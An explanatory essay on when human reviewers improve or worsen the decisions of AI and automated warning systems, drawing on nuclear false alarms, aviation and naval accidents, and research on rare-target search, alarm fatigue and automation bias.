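If losses are typical where AI is stronger than people, they will become more common as AI improves. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that this is about to happen in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they think doctors who correct an AI's errors are likely to make its performance worse, and that AI could be ready to work alone on some medical tasks by 2030. One of the four runs the health company Curai Health, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, disagreed, telling Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors "have to be in the loop".

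Simple arithmetic supports part of the essay's argument. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an AI's errors but spoils 5% of its right answers. If the AI is right in 73 cases out of 100, the reviewer corrects about 16 and spoils about 4, raising the total to about 86. If the AI is right in 95 cases, the same reviewer corrects 3 and spoils almost 5, and the total falls to about 93. The reviewer has to overrule a more accurate AI more selectively to improve its results.

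People may also become less motivated to check an AI's work as the AI improves. In a discussion reported by Wharton Human AI Research, Gérard Cachon, a professor at the Wharton School, points out that as an AI's errors become rarer, careful checking is less likely to find one, so it costs more to get people to check carefully.

But the loss of 0.54 that Vaccaro and colleagues found is an average from past experiments, most of which gave people no chance to learn from the outcomes. A person might still improve on a stronger AI, especially with information that the AI lacks.

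### Few of these experiments involve rare events

Most experiments of this kind would be too small to study rare events. If 1% of cases were events, about three quarters of participants who judged 30 cases would never see one. In the radiology experiment, participants put the average probability of a condition at 23%, far higher than the base rates in most alert systems.

Accuracy, the usual measure of success, also suits rare events poorly. An AI that never raised an alert could be more accurate than a person who caught most of the events but raised some false alarms, and adding that person could appear to make the AI's performance worse. To apply the relative-skill result to alerts, researchers would have to compare people and AI by how much harm their errors cause.

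*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that measured a rare outcome, treatment failure, in real patients. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide primary care, to work with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial could not establish a benefit.

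The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, which is large by the standards of this research. But a trial would need more than 21,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Adding a third group to test the AI alone would require still more patients, and those in that group would have to receive treatment that no clinician had approved.

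## What did people do when warning systems raised the alarm?

Researchers can't run a trial of how people respond to a nuclear attack, so the evidence on the rarest alerts comes from history. Since 1960, warning systems in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia have several times shown missiles that did not exist or posed no threat. Officers had only minutes to decide whether to believe the warnings.

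### The radar that detected the moon

On 5 October 1960, a US early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland appeared to detect dozens of Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent more pulses, so the moon can look like a much closer object reflecting a later pulse.

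The warning went to NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for detecting an attack on North America. Radars of this kind gave about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive, and NORAD did not yet have the satellites that later provided a cross-check. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack that day implausible. NORAD went to its highest level of readiness, but officers soon realised that the warning was false. The mistake did little harm because they could lower the level again.

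### Thousands of signals and four emergencies

By the late 1970s, the United States could detect missiles in two physically different ways. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. NORAD received all of this data. Three other command posts received NORAD's analysis and some data directly from the sensors: the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

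Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how officers handled an unclear signal. Duty officers first discussed the signal by telephone in a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers and began steps to protect US forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

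| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore held about seven conferences a day and discussed a possible threat to North America about twice a week. Some of the routine conferences concerned changes to the sensors, so these figures overstate the number of suspicious signals. Even so, people resolved a great many of these signals without incident.

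One of the four threat assessment conferences concerned a real launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine during training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Colonel William Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Another conference, in October 1979, began after a West Coast radar misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile about to land off Oregon. The rules technically required the duty officers to bring in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officers considered this but did not do it at once, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979).

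Officers could also judge a warning by what they knew of how an attack would unfold. When a radar system produced a false warning in June 1978, they had good reason to doubt it from the start, because other sensors should have detected an attack earlier. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, wrote that the conference on the warning ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer error.

### Exercise data on live screens

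The most convincing false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when test data simulating a Soviet attack reached the live displays at NORAD and other command posts. The screens showed about 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had all the signs of a full-scale attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The pattern itself gave no reason to dismiss the alarm.

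The sensors gave the officers better evidence. In a memo to Carter that Odom (1979) enclosed with *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's assessment took eight.

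Meanwhile, at least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Missile crews also received a preliminary warning, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces moved to a higher state of readiness. Brown told Carter that none did, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. In either case, the commanders could reverse everything they had ordered.

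The incident probably would not have happened if NORAD had tested its software on a separate computer. It had asked for one, according to the National Security Archive, but did not get the money.

### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup command post's screen showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised the readiness of any forces, but NORAD began looking for a fault. Six days later, the fault produced a much longer false alarm.

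Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the night from the Senate investigation, Pentagon documents and a NORAD chronology. These disagree on some details, so the order of events is more certain than every minute. Times are for Washington:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of any launch. |
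| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 02:28 | NORAD gives an "all clear", as no sensor has detected a missile. |
| 02:29 | SAC's screen has cleared. Around this time, crews receive an order to shut down their engines but stay in the aircraft. |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
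| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference. Soon afterwards, a screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed. |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false. |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference. |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 02:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no". |
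| 02:57 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 02:58 | SAC stands its crews down. |

The false numbers came from a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's analysis to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route, so its staff could not see the false attack that appeared at the other posts.

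Officers had three reasons to doubt the warning, according to Hart and Goldwater. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. Air Force personnel told the investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

SAC's decision to start engines was still reasonable. If submarines had launched missiles from near the coast, bombers might have had only a few minutes to escape. Starting an engine takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so even a small chance of attack can justify it. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to Carter, Brown noted that SAC took such precautions even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

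The decision to hold a threat assessment conference at 02:49, nine minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false, is much harder to defend. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer used the conference to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation far too generous and sees no reason why the officers could not have ended the incident earlier. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off because the procedures linked that step to the conference, and stayed up for several hours. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the president's command aircraft had also taxied into position, but an officer saw that the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens and told the crew to wait, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later.

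On 6 June, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault when false missiles appeared on its displays again. Technicians had installed a program to catch the error, but it did not stop the false data. SAC started its engines again, although its officers now had reason to expect false warnings. This time the Pentagon did not escalate to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false display. SAC's crews remained on standby for another 13 minutes, which Podvig considers unjustified.

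### When did Brzezinski receive his call?

The best-known story about these false alarms has a much more frightening ending. Robert Gates, a colleague of Brzezinski's who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom called Brzezinski in the middle of the night to say that about 200 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no attack.

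Sources disagree about the date of the call. The National Security Archive dated it to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 account, and Brzezinski himself gave the same month in a 2013 interview described in WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

The June date fits the details better. Forden writes that the November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning, and the June one at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington. The numbers in the story also resemble the repeated 2s that the faulty chip produced. Odom also wrote that he monitored the Pentagon's conference call that June night, which he called "eerie". But Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November, and even Kimball combines the June date with the November cause. People may have merged the two incidents in their memories.

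Whichever date is right, Brzezinski recalled being ready to recommend a nuclear response, which Carter would still have had to order. He had much less evidence than the duty officers, who could compare the displays with the sensors. If his memory was accurate, the most senior person in the warning chain came closest to making a disastrous mistake, and a call about the sensor data stopped him.

### Did "human safeguards" prevent a disaster?

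Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he considered the computer failures very serious, but that the "human safeguards" had worked well. A week later he wrote that because of these safeguards there was no chance of any irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, was much less reassured. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he argued that the same false alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He saw them as accidents to be expected in complex organisations, and as signs of deeper faults in the design of the command system. By blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape, officials could go on believing that the whole system was foolproof.

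Podvig objects that the operators gave considerable weight to a screen of random numbers even though they had good evidence from the sensors that there was no attack. Their checklists had no step for saying that the system was behaving strangely and they did not trust it. Podvig asks readers to imagine a sophisticated AI assessment in place of the numbers. A call to NORAD might then settle nothing if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion.

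The record partly supports both sides. As Brown said, people stopped the false alarms from leading to anything irreversible, but they could do so because they had sensors that did not share the computer's error. Without those sensors, even sensible officers would have found the November display very hard to reject. Much of the credit for the human safeguards therefore belongs to whoever designed these separate sources of evidence.

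The evidence on whether officials learned from their mistakes is also mixed. After June 1980, they made changes to address specific weaknesses that the incidents had exposed. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display of what it was sending to other command posts. SAC's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data under most conditions. NORAD's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, also describes a rule that SAC should wait for either NORAD's confidence in a warning or direct data.

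Some officials wanted a wider review. Odom argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the military should not investigate the problems alone. He also wanted forces that could survive a large attack, so that a president would not have to respond within five or ten minutes. Others resisted outside scrutiny. One complained in a White House memo, published by the Office of the Historian, that a proposed study would turn the warning system into an "analysts' amusement park".

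### What Petrov knew, and what he assumed

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is the most famous case of a person overruling a warning system. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The system showed one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

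Petrov had little evidence to check the warning against. Other readings from the satellite system agreed with it, and poor weather prevented a visual check. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, but they could only detect missiles later in flight. Chatham House, a London think tank, estimates that there were 8 to 15 minutes for checks. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he reported the warning as a false alarm.

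Petrov distrusted the alarm partly because he knew the system. Engineers had rushed it into service, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. Even the high reliability rating made him suspicious, because he doubted the system could justify it. In this respect he resembled the better bail judges, who had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

He also believed that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false alarm, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The sun, the satellite and a US missile base in Montana had lined up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the missile fields from a different angle.

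Petrov's assumption was useful because a handful of missiles is much more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. But it would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles, and it would not have helped identify the American false alarm of November 1979, when the display showed the kind of attack he expected. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches.

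Podvig doubts the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He praises Petrov's judgment and courage, but points out that people several levels above him would have decided whether to launch. He thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory rather than launch on a satellite warning alone. At most, the warning might have led to a preliminary command that prepared the forces to receive a launch order. Chatham House also describes Soviet policy as launching under attack, although it says elsewhere that the incident could easily have led to nuclear war.

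Petrov may not have been able to keep the warning from his superiors. According to Forden and colleagues, the system may have sent it to the Soviet General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled that its officers were calling him for information. His report probably made it easier for them to dismiss the warning. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed it.

### The letter that did not reach the radar operators

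On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected it correctly, but its flight resembled that of a US submarine-launched missile. They feared it might carry a nuclear warhead that would explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

There was good evidence against this. Forden notes that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and that Russian satellites watching the US missile fields should have shown no launches. Norway had also written to neighbouring governments on 21 December, giving the launch site and the range of possible dates, but the letter apparently never reached the radar operators.

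The officers probably had less than ten minutes. They passed the warning up, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase he would use to communicate with his commanders about a nuclear strike. Some accounts say he did so within minutes of the launch, but others, reported by Chatham House, say officials staged the event a day later to show that Russia's forces were ready. Activating the briefcase would have been reversible either way.

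Forden describes Russia as briefly poised for a full-scale nuclear attack, but the disputed briefcase story is weak support for such a strong claim. The incident more clearly shows the importance of information, because the people reviewing the signal did not have a letter that could have settled the matter.

### When people made the fatal mistake

In other cases, people made the wrong decision even though the machines' information was correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter.

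The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. One also reported a military signal, which may have come from another aircraft at the airport. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He ordered radio warnings, but the airliner did not reply.

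Fogarty thought that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The ship's displays added to the problem, because the large screens did not show altitude and the crew had to read it from smaller ones. The commander of the USS *Sides*, a nearby ship, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. A more careful look at the machine's data could have saved the airliner, so the tragedy was not a case of people trusting a machine too much.

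In the collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, a person and an automated alert directly conflicted. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height. Both had collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided. A Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew descended. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but followed the controller, who repeated his order because he did not know about the automated instructions. The planes collided about 36 seconds after those instructions began, killing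 all 71 people on board.

The investigators did not blame only the crew. The controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the ground warning system. The rules on whether to obey the controller or the alert were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now clearly state that pilots should follow the alert even if a controller says otherwise. When there are only seconds to act and the system has better information than the person giving orders, a clear rule is safer than leaving the crew to choose.

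In Hawaii, people caused a false alarm without any faulty sensor. On 13 January 2018, residents received a message that a ballistic missile was on its way, and a correction took 38 minutes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, later found that a supervisor had run an unannounced drill with a recorded message that included the words "this is not a drill". The employee who sent the alert said he believed the attack was real. Early reports, such as Shephard Media's *US defends false missile alert*, had said that someone pushed the wrong button during a shift change.

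The software asked him to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, and he did, because he still held the same mistaken belief. Nobody else had to approve the message. A second person who had heard the whole recording might have stopped it, because the recording also said that it was an exercise. Route Fifty's *Hawaii and the Horror of Human Error* (2018) quotes the FCC's chairman as saying soon after the alert that Hawaii had lacked reasonable safeguards. The agency also had not prepared a correction in advance, which made the false alarm last much longer.

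### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

The nuclear false alarms test only half of the task, because no real attack took place. An officer who dismissed every warning would have made the right decision each time. It is therefore misleading to count these cases as successes for human judgment and the other cases as failures.

People at the time worried about missing a real attack. Brown wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who handled the false data well could also have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had introduced similar data first. Nobody could answer their question from the events of June 1980.

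Even for false alarms, there are too few cases to estimate how often people fail. If people handled half of all threat assessment conferences disastrously, they would still get through four in a row about one time in sixteen, so the four successes in 1979 and 1980 are weak evidence of a low failure rate. The thousands of routine conferences don't solve this problem, because most involved signals that were much easier to dismiss.

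The record is also incomplete. NORAD's staff thought that equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but they did not record these incidents before June 1980. The public learned of the brief alarm of 28 May only when documents became available decades later. The same was true of Odom's early-morning call in October 1979, which he found "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The Soviet Union kept Petrov's false alarm secret, and the first public account appeared in the 1990s. Other incidents may still be secret, and they may differ from the ones we know about.

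Comparing the famous successes with the famous failures can't show how reliable people are, because some outcomes are more likely to be recorded than others. A crash or a shooting leads to an official investigation, but nobody investigates the many occasions when a ship's crew correctly recognises an airliner or a pilot follows a collision alert. With nuclear weapons, failures could be the ones missing from the record, since a false alarm that caused a full-scale war might leave nobody to study it.

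### What governments have promised

Several governments have nevertheless committed to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under a US law of December 2024, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires deliberate human action.

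The agreement between Biden and Xi was a political statement with no system of inspection. It covered only the decision itself, whereas the 2022 commitment also covers the information behind it. The wider scope matters because, as Podvig points out, leaders already depend on computer-processed information. A president could personally make the final decision and still be relying on a false warning.

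Human control can also involve very little human judgment. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could launch a semi-automatic retaliatory strike if leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons had exploded. A few officers in a deep bunker would still have had to act, according to the National Security Archive, but they might have had no way to investigate what had happened.

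In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution called for human control and oversight, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

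## Why do reviewers miss rare events or approve what they should stop?

After the false missile warnings of 1980, Harold Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Researchers have since tested for similar problems among radiologists, prescribers, air traffic controllers and students. They have found that review can fail in several separate ways, some of which lead people to dismiss true alerts and others to accept false ones.

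### Radiologists who missed the same cancers

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. In their study, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

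Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

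WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011) reports that Wolfe cautioned that the set contained an unusual number of difficult cases. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of how many cancers radiologists miss in ordinary work.

The clinic also differed from the laboratory in other ways. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists were likely to try harder in the clinic, where the cases looked like real patients, and that this would have reduced misses there. But they may also have been busier or interrupted more often. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal images.

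### A stricter standard for saying yes

Most researchers explain the effect with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell events from non-events and how suspicious a case must look before the person says yes (the *criterion*). With a stricter criterion, a person misses more events and makes fewer false positives, even if they can tell the two apart as well as before.

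*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one (Hedges' g = 1.80, 95% CI 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The shift was larger when people received feedback after every search, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

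The mammogram results fit this explanation only partly. Radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the normal images in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If their ability had stayed the same, a criterion strict enough to miss 30% of the cancers should have cut false positives to about 10%, assuming that the suspiciousness of images with and without cancer follows bell curves of equal width. The radiologists may therefore also have been somewhat worse at distinguishing cancers from normal images in the clinic, although 50 normal images are too few to be sure.

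It is often sensible to require stronger evidence before flagging a rare event. When the share of cases with cancer falls from 50% to 1%, the odds of cancer fall by a factor of 99. Anyone who weighs misses against false positives as before should then require evidence 99 times as strong. By the same rough calculation, the radiologists required evidence only about twice as strong. If they had applied their laboratory criterion to ordinary patients with the same error rates, they would have raised about 130 more false positives for each extra cancer found.

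For someone who reviews alerts, the relevant prevalence is the share of alerts that are real. In the million-case example this is 0.94%, almost the same as in the clinic. A reviewer who missed 30% of the true alerts instead of 12% would miss 17 more of the 95 detected events. Removing false alerts should therefore help reviewers recognise the true ones, as well as save time.

Reviewers are even more likely to miss unusual kinds of event. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. A reviewer could do well on the common types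 of true alert and still dismiss most of the rare ones.

### Stopping too soon, or thinking about something else

People sometimes fail to look at a target at all, which a strict criterion can't explain. They also give up a search sooner when they seldom find anything, and sometimes they answer before they have finished thinking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses in their experiment were hasty responses by people who knew they had seen a target. When participants had a chance to correct their last answer, they caught these mistakes. An "undo" button is a simple remedy, but it would not help a radiologist who never noticed the tumour.

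Boredom could be a larger cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

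If the researchers are right, breaks and shorter shifts might help more than telling people to be less strict. But they did not control when people's minds wandered, so part of the link could have another cause. Searching for Ts is also duller than searching for cancer, so the result may not fully apply to cancer screening.

An experiment with simulated video surveillance offers some support for the attention account. Participants missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, but 25% when there were 25 threats, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as a person brandishing a knife, so participants probably missed them because they weren't paying attention, not because they considered the evidence insufficient.

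In laboratory tasks, people usually detect fewer targets as time passes, a pattern called the vigilance decrement. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found no such decline among 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. As a session went on, the experts became faster and raised fewer false positives, while the share of cancers they found did not measurably change. Kunar and colleagues suggest that mammogram readers stay motivated because finding cancer matters to them. The same may not hold for someone who watches a screen where almost nothing happens.

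### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect either fail or reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Deliberately slowing people down did not help.

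Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's motivation instead. In their first experiment, people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancer added. The researchers falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and became no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a second experiment, the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms. Misses did not fall, and false alarms still rose.

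Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters but did not help them find cancers. Explaining the medical importance of the task reduced the number of cancers they missed, but it would probably help radiologists less because they already know why the task matters.

Kunar and colleagues also report that the effect shrinks when two people search the same image. A second reader could catch targets the first missed through inattention, as well as doubtful cases. That may be why *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted test cases detected no more cancers than double screening. But a second reader is expensive and may make the same errors as the first.

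### Do false alarms teach people to ignore alerts?

People who receive many alerts may stop paying attention to them, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. The narrower term *cry-wolf effect* means that people stop responding because earlier alerts were false. In laboratory experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Someone who answered at that rate in the million-case example, without looking at the evidence, would answer about 95 of the 10,094 alerts and on average catch less than one of the 95 real events.

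Prescribing software provides some of the best evidence on overridden alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts about drug orders and found that prescribers overrode 53% of them. The researchers judged about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate, so a high override rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped thinking about the alerts.

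More worryingly, prescribers overrode two types of alert at almost the same rate, 77% for alerts about allergies and 78% for alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. If prescribers had considered each alert on its merits, they should have overridden far fewer of the kidney alerts.

Repetition seems to be part of the problem. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that the 112 primary care clinicians they studied became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when a larger share were repeats for the same patient. Workload itself had no clear effect, and clinicians did not gradually tire of newly introduced alerts. A hospital might therefore get better responses by suppressing repeats, even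 if it can't make the alerts more accurate.

Air traffic controllers have coped much better with false alarms. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 automated warnings that two aircraft might come too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these included true warnings or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often begun to redirect the aircraft before the warning sounded.

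Studies disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to heed tornado warnings. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people would take shelter. People may not do what they tell a survey they would. The casualty figures could also reflect other differences between places, such as how well houses withstand wind.

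Controllers and prescribers may differ because of what else they can see. A controller is already watching the aircraft on radar and can judge a warning in seconds, but a prescriber may have to open another record to check a kidney alert. If this is why they differ, false alarms should reduce people's trust less when the software shows the relevant test result beside the alert.

### When the system is wrong and nobody objects

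*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it with students doing a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the instruments. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

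Missed events are especially relevant to rare dangers. When a usually reliable system gives no warning, people may assume there is nothing to look for and miss something they would have noticed without the system.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. More automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

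Johnson (2025), writing about industrial systems, treats this trade-off as clear. But Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason for a missile-warning centre or a nuclear plant to test how its staff handle a failure, but a poor basis for predicting how badly they will do.

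A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the AI's help while researchers cut its reliability from 90% to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, and few noticed the AI's decline without a prompt.

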